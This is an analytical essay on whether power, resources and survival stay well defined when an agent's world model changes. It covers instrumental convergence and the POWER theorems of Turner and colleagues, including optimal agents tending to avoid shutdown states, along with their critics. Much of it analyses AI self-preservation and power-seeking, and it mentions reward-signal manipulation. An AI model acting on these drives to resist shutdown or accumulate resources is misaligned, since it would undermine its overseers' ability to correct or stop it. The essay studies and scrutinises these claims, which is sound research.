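# Whether power and resources remain well-defined quantities when an agent's ontology changes

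## What would it take for power, resources or survival to keep their meaning when a world model changes?

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal. To choose well, it needs a model of which situations can arise, what objects they contain and what each action leads to. The states, objects and dynamics in that model are the agent's *ontology*. (Philosophers use the word for the study of what exists, but here it covers only what exists according to one agent's model.) An agent that learns will sometimes replace a model that is wrong or too coarse with a better one. This replacement is an *ontology change*.

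When an agent's ontology changes, its goals may no longer be well defined, because goals are usually defined in terms of a model. For example, an agent might have the goal of storing phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off. When the agent learns about oxygen, its goal is not well defined in its new ontology, and it cannot plan until it has settled what the goal now means. De Blanc (2011) called this an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. People go through something similar. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild the aims that depended on that faith.

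Staying in existence, holding plenty of resources and keeping options open seem to help an agent whatever the world turns out to contain, so these aims look safer than others when its world model changes. But the agent also uses a model to identify resources and options, so it takes an argument to show that these terms keep their meaning when the model changes.

### The corridor and the thermometer

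In de Blanc's main example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four locations. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to move past either end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end, or neither. Its goal is to be at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five locations.

The agent's goal was a table of four values, 0, 0, 0 and 1, one for each position in the old corridor, but the new corridor has five positions. De Blanc thinks the sensible goal is still the right end. With a bit of a stretch, he also allows the position one step short of it, since the corridor is longer than the agent expected. In the old corridor, the place where the agent sees the right end was also the fourth position from the left, so nobody had to decide which of the two the goal was about until the new corridor separated them. De Blanc's remedy, a procedure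 that matches new states to old ones by how they behave, picks the right end.

In his other, harder example, an agent schooled in classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a given temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model of the world, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new ontology may not refer to them. Human physicists went through this change and still use thermometers, so the goal is recoverable. But they had to work out what temperature meant in the new model, which they could not do from the old definition alone.

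One way to avoid the problem is to define goals over the agent's own inputs. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, maximises the numbers arriving on its reward channel, and the possible sequences of inputs stay the same whichever model the agent uses to explain them. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and a reward signal is only a stand-in for that, one the agent may try to manipulate. He does, however, treat the agent's *interface*, the set of observations it can receive and actions it can send out, as a fixed property of its body, and this is the only thing that stays constant in his examples.

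### Drives that serve almost any goal

The case for thinking that survival and resources differ from temperature starts with Omohundro (2007), who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". On his account, such systems will model and improve their own workings. They will clarify their goals and write them as utility functions, which give each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and they will behave much like rational economic agents. They will protect their utility functions from alteration and the instruments that measure utility from corruption. They will also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

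Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explained the reasoning with a robot that plays chess. Once the robot is switched off, it plays no more chess, so letting that happen is a very bad move given its goal, even if nobody gave it a separate goal of surviving. Similarly, having more of what he called the basic resources (space, time, free energy and matter) helps with almost any goal. He said he did not care what the goal was, or whether the system consisted of neural nets or theorem provers.

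The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, separates final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, from instrumental ones, which it values for what they lead to. His *instrumental convergence* thesis is that attaining certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He gives five categories:

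- self-preservation;
- goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent keeps its present final goals;
- cognitive enhancement;
- technological perfection, meaning more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values;
- resource acquisition.

Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. He says that filing a tax return serves many human purposes, but nobody has a drive to do it.

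The word "power" hardly appears in either man's paper. It became the umbrella term later, as Tarsney recounts in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Most items on the lists fit under it, as does keeping one's options open. An agent has at least some power to pursue its goals while it is alive and none once it is dead, and resources and information add to that power. Tarsney quotes Joseph Carlsmith's remark that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition".

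Philosophers dispute the thesis. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes that an agent's intrinsic desires are drawn at random and asks what instrumental rationality then favours. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards keeping one's desires, but on Tarsney's reading he does not find that power-seeking is a convergent goal. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim about power, but argues that one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. This dispute is about what follows once a model is in place. Tarsney, for example, fixes a finite set of possible outcomes at the start and lets the goals vary over it. The question about ontology change is what happens when that set itself can be revised.

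### Why the drives seem neutral

A resource is whatever helps with most goals, so the concept doesn't depend on any particular kind of thing. If an agent learns that its world consists of fields and not little hard balls, resources are whatever in those fields helps with most goals. Similarly, a country can replace all its notes and coins, and its citizens will still know what money is because they know it by what it does. A goal about paperclips does depend on a particular kind of thing, and if the new model has no place for paperclips, the goal no longer refers to anything in the model.

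LessWrong's *Instrumental convergence* argues that superintelligences with very different goals would all want to transport matter and energy efficiently. It gives the example of one that wants paperclips, one that wants diamonds, one that wants to keep a single button pressed, and one that wants a flourishing civilisation across the galaxies. On this argument, a person who came across a huge alien machine strung with superconducting cables could recognise it as the product of high technology before knowing what it was for.

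*Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, by the physicist Max Tegmark (2014), reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Tegmark imagines an AI with the goal of maximising the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance, but then reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and finds that there are no souls. He argues that any goal framed in our present understanding could become undefined in the same way, including "the meaningfulness of human life". In his view, the only goals we can now program that are sure to stay well defined are ones expressed purely in physical quantities, such as particle arrangements, energy, entropy and "causal entropy", a quantity from work by Alex Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer that he describes as a proxy for future opportunities. By this argument, a goal very like keeping one's options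 open is sure to stay well defined, but most of what people care about is not.

A goal defined in physical quantities can still lose its meaning, as de Blanc's temperature goal did when the physics changed. "Particle" is also a term in a theory, and Tegmark acknowledges that we do not yet fully know the laws of physics. His quantities are sure to keep their meaning only if the theory that supplies them is final.

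The argument from function does better because it doesn't rely on a particular physics. But Bostrom's definition refers to a range of goals, to situations, and to chances of success. Goals rank outcomes, and the model specifies which outcomes there are. Situations are states of the model, and the chances come from its dynamics. So a functional definition of a resource leaves out matter and energy but still depends on the model. Whether that dependence is strong enough to matter is a question about details, and pointing out that the definition is functional doesn't settle it.

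Agents of this kind can also be expected to run into ontology changes often, because the argument for their drives implies that they will look for new models too. Tegmark lists a better world model, along with better hardware and software, among the things any goal-directed AI has an incentive to seek, and Bostrom expects agents to value many kinds of information. Tegmark sees a tension between this incentive to improve the world model and the idea that an AI would keep its original goals. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, discussed this "physics challenge" as one of four lines of criticism of the framework and judged the criticisms far from conclusive.

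### A world with three states

The standard way to make states, chances and goals exact is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. An MDP consists of a list of states, the actions available in each, and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. A reward function then assigns a number to each state. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, usually counting later rewards for a little less than earlier ones.

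Suppose a robot can be in the hall, workshop or cellar of a house, and each room is one state. In the hall, it can stay, pull the workshop door, or drop through a hatch into the cellar. Pulling the door gets it into the workshop nine times in ten, and otherwise it stays in the hall. From the workshop, it can stay or go back. The cellar has no ladder, so the robot can never leave it. This model is "Markov", which means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Even if the door has just stuck five times in a row, the next pull still has a nine in ten chance of working.

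Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for each moment in the workshop and nothing elsewhere. It should then pull at the door until it opens, which takes a little over one pull on average. If the reward is in the cellar instead, it should drop through the hatch. From the hall the robot can achieve either goal after a short delay, but from the cellar it can achieve only the second. Someone who didn't know the robot's goal would therefore guess that the hall was the better place to be. Formal work on power turns that guess into a number by averaging over possible goals.

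(The corridor has one more complication. The robot always knows which room it is in, whereas de Blanc's agent gets the same view from both middle locations and has to infer where it is.)

An ontology can change by splitting, merging or replacement. In *splitting*, one old state becomes several, as when the robot learns that the house's cellar is really a wine cellar and a coal cellar with a passage between them. An old goal carries over easily if both cellars get the reward that the one cellar had. The robot can also now express new goals, such as being among the coal. In *merging*, several old states become one, as when the morning star and the evening star of ancient observers both turned out to be Venus. If the robot's new model treats hall and workshop alike as "upstairs", a goal that rewarded being in the workshop but not the hall no longer determines the reward for being upstairs. In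 *replacement*, no new state or group of states corresponds to an old one, as when atoms give way to a quantum description.

Real changes may not fit neatly under one heading, and even de Blanc's corridor doesn't. Each end of the old corridor matches one end of the new one. The two middle locations become three, but no way of sorting those three under the old two reproduces how the agent actually moves. Under the old model, an agent that starts at the left end and moves right three times sees the right end, but in the real corridor it sees neither end at that point and needs a fourth move.

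### Defining it, ranking by it, wanting it

"Does power keep its meaning?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One test is whether the quantity can be defined in each ontology at all, which is often easy to pass. Suppose an agent measures its options by counting the locations it can reach within two moves, including its current one. The procedure works as well for five locations as for four. Passing this test may not be very useful, either. Tegmark's soul-saving AI might have a valid procedure for counting souls that returns zero in every state of its new model. The count would be defined but wouldn't help the AI choose between actions.

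The old and new versions may also rank situations differently. In the four-location corridor, the count of reachable places is 3 at each end and 4 at both middle locations, so the middle two tie. With five locations, it is 3 at each end, 5 in the centre and 4 on either side of the centre, which breaks the tie. This doesn't seem to be a failure, because the agent has learned that the corridor is longer than it thought. Likewise, if the robot finds a staircase out of the cellar, it should rank the cellar higher, and a good measure of power would reflect such news. A change in ranking is worrying when the agent has learned nothing and has only switched to an equally accurate description that divides the world differently. Rankings based on a count of places may change in this way, since the total depends on what one calls a place. Power, resources and survival should therefore be *ontology-neutral*,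 meaning that they keep the same definition, and the same ranking of situations, under every adequate description of the world.

Even if an instrumental good stays well defined, the agent may not keep pursuing it. An agent wants such goods for the sake of its final goal, so if that goal loses its meaning, the reason for wanting them is in doubt. After its discovery, the soul-saving AI may know exactly what money and electricity are in its new model but have no definite use for them.

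An agent can also lose interest in a particular means while its final goal stays intact. Bostrom notes that software agents can easily switch bodies or make exact copies of themselves, so preserving one physical machine need not matter much to them. That machine's survival is no harder to define than before, but the agent has found that its goal doesn't depend on it.

Goal-content integrity is the awkward item on Bostrom's list, because an ontology change puts in doubt what the agent is supposed to preserve. Bostrom notes in a footnote, citing de Blanc, that an agent that changes its ontology might also change how it represents its goal, to transpose the old representation into the new ontology. On that reading, the drive to keep one's goals becomes a drive to translate them faithfully. But "stand at the right end" already had two candidate translations in the corridor example, and an agent's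 resolve to keep its goal doesn't determine which one to use.

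## How do the power-seeking theorems define power, and what do they hold fixed?

In the three-room house, the hall looked better than the cellar because the robot could achieve more goals from the hall. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) quantified this idea and proved theorems about it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They start with a *rewardless MDP*, a finite MDP without its reward function, which amounts to an ontology with no goal attached. They then vary the goal while holding the ontology fixed, and work out what optimal behaviour tends to look like.

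### A world with eight states

Their running example has eight states. From the start, the agent can go left, go right, or enter a shutdown state that it can never leave. Each side has an entrance that leads into a room, with no way back to the start. The left room has states L1 and L2, and the right room has R1 and R2. In the right room, the agent can stay in either state or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in L1 or move to L2, but from L2 it has to return to L1 on the next step.

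A *policy* is a rule that picks one action for each state. A policy's *visit distribution* from a given starting state is a tally of the agent's visits to every state, with later visits counting for less. The *discount rate*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less. A visit now counts as 1, a visit one step later as γ, a visit two steps later as γ², and so on. If γ is 0.9, an agent that starts in the shutdown state and stays there forever has a tally of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 for that state and 0 for every other state.

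The shutdown state allows only this tally. From L1 the agent has two tallies: 10 for L1 if it stays, or about 5.3 for L1 and 4.7 for L2 if it goes back and forth. From R1 it has three, because it can stay, go back and forth, or move to R2 and stay there. Turner and colleagues treat these sets of tallies as the agent's options, but they don't count an option if no goal makes it uniquely best. Going back and forth between R1 and R2 is excluded, since the agent does at least as well by staying in whichever has the higher reward. Going back and forth between L1 and L2 still counts, because the agent has no other way to keep returning to L2.

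A goal assigns a reward to each state, and the value of a policy is the sum, over all states, of its tally for that state times the state's reward. Suppose R2 has a reward of 1 and every other state has 0. Starting from R1 with γ at 0.9, staying put has a value of 0, going back and forth between R1 and R2 has a value of about 4.7, and moving to R2 and staying there has a value of 9. The highest of these, 9, is the *optimal value* of R1 for that goal.

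### Averaging over goals

Turner and colleagues borrow from philosophy the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. A state's optimal value measures how well an agent starting there can do at one goal, so its average over many goals should measure power. This average requires a *reward distribution*, a probability distribution over possible reward functions.

The plain average has two defects. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can do nothing about. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, since the visits in a tally always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. The definition of POWER corrects both:

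POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V(s, γ) is the optimal value of state s for a reward function R, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and the average is over the reward distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current visit. The discounted weights of the remaining visits sum to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes them sum to 1 and puts POWER on the same scale as the rewards. POWER is therefore the expected reward per step from the next step onwards, with nearer steps weighted more, if the agent acts optimally for each reward function.

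If each state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent gets the same reward there forever and that reward averages 1/2. R1 has a POWER of 2/3, because the agent can settle in whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward, and the higher of the two averages 2/3. Neither value depends on γ. L1 has a POWER of about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because an agent that prefers L2 can be there only every other step.

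With three places to settle, the figure rises to 3/4. The robot's hall scores this when γ is so close to 1 that a stuck door hardly matters, while the cellar scores 1/2. No state can score more than the average of the highest reward in the world. A state reaches this maximum if the agent can get from it to any state in one step and stay there. In a world of eight states with these rewards, the maximum is 8/9.

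An action *seeks POWER* compared with another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. Such an action can still be the worse choice for most goals. In an example from Turner and colleagues, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4, because three resting places remain open, and going north-east leads to one with POWER 2/3, because only two do. Yet north-east is the better move for two goals in three, and for those goals going north is a detour.

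The figures also depend on the reward distribution. If the shutdown state is certain to have a reward of 1 and every other state a reward of 0, the shutdown state has a POWER of 1 and R1 has a POWER of 0. Turner and colleagues use the word "most" because they wanted a claim that didn't rest on one choice of distribution.

### What "most reward functions" means

A *permutation* of the states reassigns the same list of rewards among them. The permutation that swaps L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 turns "stay in L1" into "stay in R1", and "go back and forth between L1 and L2" into "go back and forth between R1 and R2". The agent in R1 can do both, and it can also move to R2 and stay there. Turner and colleagues then say that the options at R1 *contain a copy* of the options at L1. In general, one set of options contains a copy of another if swapping some pairs of states, and leaving the rest alone,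 turns every option in the second set into an option in the first.

The main argument takes a reward function that makes L1 worth more than R1 and swaps the rewards. An agent in R1 can now do what it would have done in L1 and collect the same rewards, so R1 is now worth at least as much as L1 was. Before the swap, an agent in R1 could have done anything an agent in L1 can do now, for the same rewards, so L1 is now worth at most what R1 was. Since L1 was worth more before the swap, R1 is worth more after it. Each reward function that favours L1 therefore has its own partner that favours R1, but the reverse need not hold, because R1 has an extra option. The same reasoning works for reward distributions and POWER.

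The *orbit* of a reward distribution is the set of all its permuted versions. Formally, one state has more POWER than another for *most* distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many versions put it strictly ahead as put it strictly behind. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote that the state with more options cannot lose.

R1 can tie with L1, though. The eight reward functions that give a reward of 1 to a single state and 0 to the others form one orbit. R1 has more POWER than L1 when the reward is in R1 or R2, L1 has more when it is in L1 or L2, and neither has any in the other four cases. That two-to-two tie is enough for "most". The result is stricter when R1 has extra options that some goal makes uniquely best, as here, but only in that R1 is strictly ahead for some distributions. Independent uniform rewards are one example. Any permutation leaves this distribution unchanged,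 so its orbit has a single member, in which R1's POWER is 2/3 and L1's is lower.

Turner and colleagues apply the same method to actions and conclude that going right from the start tends to be optimal over going left. They also consider an agent that cares only about its average reward in the very long run, for which γ is in effect 1. If such an agent could end up staying in any of three or more states, then for any one of them, ending up somewhere else is optimal under most reward functions. Models usually represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so these agents tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, when a ghost is about to catch the player on the left, going right is optimal under most reward functions over the game's states, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would also accumulate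 resources at the expense of others.

Each version in an orbit counts once, however likely it is to be anyone's goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that one can therefore infer little from the count about how any particular agent will behave. He supposes that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values produces a man who likes robbery, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that man. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of permutations that favour crime without making him much more likely to commit one.

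Turner and colleagues grant part of this. They note that some versions in an orbit may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also think it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward bad forms of power-seeking. Thorstad's objection seems right about prediction. "Most" describes how the options in a model match up, and predicting what an agent will probably do requires a further assumption about where goals come from.

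### Agents that don't choose optimally

These theorems are about optimal agents, and trained systems are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, replaces optimality with retargetability. It covers any procedure that takes some settings, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its settings lead to the first set, some permutation of them leads to the second. Suppose a game of Pac-Man can end with a ghost, a cherry or an apple, and the agent values these at 10, 5 and 0. It picks the ghost and dies. If the ghost's value is swapped with the cherry's or the apple's, it picks a fruit and survives. Every setting that leads to death has two partners that lead to survival, so "most" here means that settings leading to survival outnumber the others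 by at least two to one. A procedure that chooses an ending at random is also retargetable, but one that always chooses the ghost isn't. The theorem still needs settings that can be permuted and a division of the outcomes into sets.

### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney objects that the earlier theorems assume too much about goals and environments. Turner and colleagues assume that an agent adds up discounted rewards over time, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume a world divided into regions with set rules for how resources grow. In Tarsney's own model, an agent moves through a decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some points, and chance determines it at others. Every path ends in one of a finite set of at least three outcomes, and the agent's utilities for these outcomes lie between 0 and 1. A plan for the whole tree produces a *lottery*, meaning a probability for each outcome.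 The agent's power at any point in the tree depends on which lotteries it can still bring about.

He then considers a *random agent*, which maximises the expected value of a randomly generated utility function. The distribution that generates the function must meet three conditions. Any reshuffling of the same utilities among the outcomes must be equally likely, no region of possible utility functions may have zero probability, and the agent must almost certainly care about something. A way of ranking positions is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower-ranked one. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent does so with probability 1. Each definition requires this to hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

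| Relation | When one position gives more power than another | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers every lottery the other does, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | It offers every lottery the other does, with room to spare in all directions | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | As for inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | Weak only |
| Permuted interiority | As for interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | Strict |

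Inclusion favours the larger set because extra lotteries never leave an agent worse off, and there is some chance that the agent prefers one of them. Interiority is stronger because, whatever lottery an agent would pick from the smaller set, it can find a slightly better one in the larger set by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. More of an all-purpose resource, such as money or energy, might put an agent in this position.

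The permuted relations can compare positions that lead to different outcomes, but they are weaker as a result. Suppose going up gives outcomes A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the labels A and B turns the lottery from going up into the first lottery from going down, so going down gives more power by permuted inclusion. But C has the same probability in all three lotteries, so only the agent's preference between A and B affects its choice. An agent that prefers A to B goes up, and one that prefers B to A goes down. These preferences are equally likely, so the agent is no more likely to go down than up, and removing the second lottery would not change which way it goes.

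Several of Bostrom's convergent goals fit this framework. On Tarsney's account, a dead agent has only one lottery available, and a living agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information never removes a lottery, since the agent can ignore what it learns. He finds the case for resources more tenuous because supposing that a resource helps with every end takes a good deal of idealisation. He also grants that inclusion and interiority will rarely rank a real agent's choices, because most actions open some possibilities and close others.

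Tarsney proves that no ranking that covers every pair of positions can be convergent, even weakly, if its strict comparisons are also to be strictly convergent. In his proof for four outcomes, an agent in position P can rule out one outcome and gets each of the other three with probability 1/3. An agent in position Q can pick a favourite, which it gets with probability 1/2, and gets each of the other three with probability 1/6. An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the rest gets an expected utility of 1 in P and 5/6 in Q, so it chooses P. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent to the rest gets 1/3 in P and 1/2 in Q, so it chooses Q. Among the distributions that meet Tarsney's three conditions, some make nearly every agent resemble the first kind and others make nearly every agent resemble the second, so any ranking of P against Q, including a tie, fails for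 some of these distributions.

POWER ranks every pair of states, but only relative to a reward distribution. Tarsney's example can be modelled as an MDP in which P and Q are states, the four outcomes are states the agent never leaves, and each state has an independent reward of either 0 or 1. Q has more POWER if rewards of 1 are rare, and P has more if rewards of 0 are rare. Both distributions treat all states alike, so that condition alone doesn't determine which of P and Q has more POWER.

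### Random desires

Gallow considers an agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random. Her desires assign a number to each way the world could be, as far as she is in a position to know. If she has n acts to choose from, Gallow counts an act as convergent when her probability of choosing it is greater than 1/n. For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each one over the other, so any result has to be about probabilities.

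The bias he finds towards acts that leave less to chance comes from averaging. An act with a certain result is scored by a single random number, which may be very high, while an act that could lead to any of fifty worlds is scored by the average of fifty such numbers, which will usually be middling. When an agent chooses the best of several acts, it tends to be one with an extreme score.

Another bias is towards acts that allow more choices later on, which is the closest thing to a preference for power that Gallow finds. He explained in a comment on a draft of the paper that this bias arises because more contingency plans begin with such acts. But those plans are less predictable, so the bias against chance favours other acts, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger in a given decision. He finds no bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources.

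Gallow argues partly that a thing can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. He says being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. His set-up may also partly explain why his conclusions differ from those of Turner and colleagues. Their model gives a shutdown state one reward, whereas Gallow's worlds are complete ways for things to be, so the world could go on in many ways after Sia's death, and she might care which.

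### What each result takes as given

| Result | States or outcomes | Actions | Dynamics | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Finite list of states, each with its own reward | Finite list | Fixed transition probabilities | All permutations of the states count equally, and one set of options contains an exact copy of another |
| Turner and Tadepalli | Two sets of outcomes to compare | Whatever the procedure chooses between | Determine which outcomes the agent can bring about | One can permute the procedure's settings |
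| Tarsney | Finite set of at least three final outcomes | Branches at each choice point | Fixed probabilities at each chance point | All reshufflings of utilities among outcomes are equally likely |
| Gallow | The ways the world could be, for all the agent knows | A given menu of acts | Probability of each world, given each act | Random desires favour no world in advance |

In every row, the list of states, outcomes or worlds is fixed before any goal is specified, and a goal is a set of numbers attached to that list. The dynamics are also fixed, although Turner and colleagues do consider an agent that hasn't learned them yet. In their example, one route leads to two endings that are equally easy to reach, and another leads to three. The second route offers an astronomical number of actions, of which one leads to the first ending, one to the second, and all the rest to the third. The route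 with three endings has more POWER, but an agent that learns by trial and error would almost never find the two rare actions, so in practice it can do more on the route with two endings.

To deal with this, they define a version of POWER that uses the policy the agent would actually follow for each goal. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and the agent cares about the long run, this POWER is 1/2 when the agent knows nothing, 3/4 when it knows everything but the two rare actions, and 5/6 when it knows those too. The agent's model of the world improves, but the list of five endings stays fixed. The agent learns which actions lead to which endings, but never learns that there is a sixth ending or that two of the five are the same.

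The results also depend on how finely someone divides up states or outcomes. Most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown because shutdown is one state among many. Thorstad points out that if a large enough network of states replaced that single state, most reward functions would favour shutdown instead. Tarsney's framework also depends on how outcomes are divided. *Absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, has at least as much expected utility as any other position, whatever the agent's goals. But he notes that it is arguably impossible if one distinguishes outcomes finely enough.

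The choice of what to permute can reverse a result while the world stays the same. Turner and Tadepalli use the first screen of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player has five actions, and suppose that the player will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If a procedure is retargetable over actions, it tends not to climb down, since there are four other actions to choose. If rewards depend on where the player ends up, most reward functions favour climbing down, since nearly all the endings require the player to be alive. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over outcomes more worrying, and also more useful in practice.

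## Can redescribing the same world change which state has more power?

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the choice between permuting actions and permuting endings reversed a result about climbing down a ladder, although the game stayed the same. Changing the list of states can also reverse a result. Suppose an agent starts to distinguish situations it used to treat as one, but learns nothing new about how to get from one part of the world to another. If POWER were ontology-neutral, the agent would still rank its situations in the same order. Whether it does depends on what happens to the reward distribution.

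### Splitting the shutdown state

Turner and colleagues' eight-state world has one shutdown state, which the agent can never leave. A new model might split shutdown into k states, such as an idle machine showing a red, green or blue light. The agent can stay in any of these states or switch between any two of them in one step, but it still can't return to the rest of the world.

One option is to draw a new random reward for every state in the new model, which gives a *redrawn distribution*. If each reward is an independent number between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down will switch to the best of the k states and stay there, so its POWER is the average of the highest of k random numbers. On average, k random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into k + 1 equal gaps, so the highest point is at k/(k + 1), which is 1/2 for one state, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. R1, in the right room, has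 a POWER of 2/3 because the agent can settle in R1 or R2. Shutdown therefore ties with R1 when k is 2 and has more POWER than R1 when k is 3, even though the only change is that the machine has some coloured lights.

The other way is to translate the old goals. In a *carried-over distribution*, all k states have whatever reward the old shutdown state had. The agent gains nothing by switching between them, so shutdown has a POWER of 1/2 however large k is, and R1 still has more POWER than shutdown.

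Merging states does not determine the merged state's reward, as with "upstairs" in the robot's house. If the new model treats R1 and R2 as a single state, "the right room", the agent could assign it the higher of the two old rewards, because it can always go to the better spot and stay there. The room's POWER would then still be 2/3. If the agent used the average instead, the POWER would drop to 1/2. In the left room, the higher reward would overstate what the agent can get, because it can be in L2 only every other step.

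Splitting a state can also change which action is best for most goals without changing which state has more POWER. If the robot in the house cares only about the long run, it should drop into the cellar when the cellar has the highest reward of the three rooms, which is true for one goal in three. Splitting the cellar into connected wine and coal cellars, each with its own reward, makes dropping best for half of all goals, and splitting it into three connected cellars makes dropping best for three in five. The hall still has more POWER than the cellars, because the robot can get to every cellar from the hall but can't come back.

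The effect reverses if the robot has no control over the new distinction. Suppose there is no passage between the two cellars and the robot lands in either with equal probability. The robot then values the drop at the average of the two cellars' rewards, which beats both the hall and the workshop for only 7 goals in 24, slightly fewer than one in three. This is Gallow's bias against leaving things to chance. So describing shutdown in more detail can make it more or less attractive to an agent with a random goal, depending on whether the agent can choose between the details.

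### When a new model keeps the old POWER

Shutdown kept its POWER of 1/2 under the carried-over distribution because the new model was a more detailed version of the old one. Researchers who study learning from rewards call the map from such a model to the simpler one an *MDP homomorphism*. Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions*, describe it as a map that preserves the structure of an MDP. It requires that:

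- every new state stands for one old state, and every old state has at least one new state standing for it;
- in each new state, every action stands for an action in the old state, and no old action lacks a counterpart;
- the probability that a new action leads into the group of states standing for some old state is the same as the probability that the old action led to that old state;
- new states have the same reward as the old states they stand for.

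When these conditions hold, each new state has the same optimal value as the old state it stands for. Panangaden and colleagues credit Ravindran and Barto with showing that, for finite MDPs, an optimal policy for the simpler model remains optimal when translated into the detailed one. *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) proves that the result about optimal values also holds when states and actions are continuous.

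The consequence for POWER is a short derivation from this standard result. Let f(s) be the old state that a new state s stands for. For any carried-over reward function, s and f(s) have the same optimal value and the same reward, so

V_new(s, γ) − R_new(s) = V_old(f(s), γ) − R_old(f(s)).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − γ)/γ and averaging over the old reward distribution gives

POWER_new(s, γ) = POWER_old(f(s), γ).

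If the new model projects exactly onto the old one and the agent translates its reward distribution, every state keeps its POWER, so the ranking stays the same. The split shutdown state and the connected cellars both meet these conditions. A cellar with a newly discovered staircase doesn't, because in the old model the robot had no chance of leaving. De Blanc's corridor doesn't either, since no grouping of the five locations reproduces the movements in the four-location model. In both cases the agent has learned something about what it can do, so its POWER should be able to change.

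If the workshop door sticks slightly more often when the hall lamp is off, the hall with the lamp on and the hall with it off are no longer exactly equivalent, so they don't count as the same state. Panangaden and colleagues note that exact equivalence isn't robust to small changes like this, and researchers instead use graded measures of how differently two states behave.

The rule is also about optimal agents. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) proves that such a map preserves optimal values, but preserving the values of arbitrary policies requires a further condition. A policy in the detailed model may behave differently in two states that the simpler model merges, in which case the simpler model has no matching policy. This matters for the version of POWER that uses the policy an agent would actually follow. In the earlier example with an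 astronomical number of actions and three endings, the actions could be replaced with three, one for each ending. An optimal agent has the same POWER either way, but an agent that learns by trial and error would quickly find all three endings in the simpler model and almost never in the detailed one.

The more serious limitation is that the rule works only when there is an old model to carry goals over from. Suppose one designer lists a single shutdown state and another lists three, and each draws independent rewards for the states on their own list. They agree about every route between the rooms and that shutdown is permanent, but disagree about whether R1 or shutdown has more POWER. R1 stays ahead if the first designer adopts the second's list and carries over the old goals, but not if the second designer's distribution is the right place to start. POWER therefore gives the same ranking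 under both descriptions only after someone decides which distribution to translate.

### Dreamland

Thorstad's point about replacing shutdown with a network of states comes from his Dreamland Problem. In Dreamland, the agent can go from any state to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in either room. By Turner and colleagues' theorem, entering Dreamland is then optimal for at least as many permuted goals as entering either room. Three dream states are enough, since one can match the right room's entrance and the other two can match R1 and R2.

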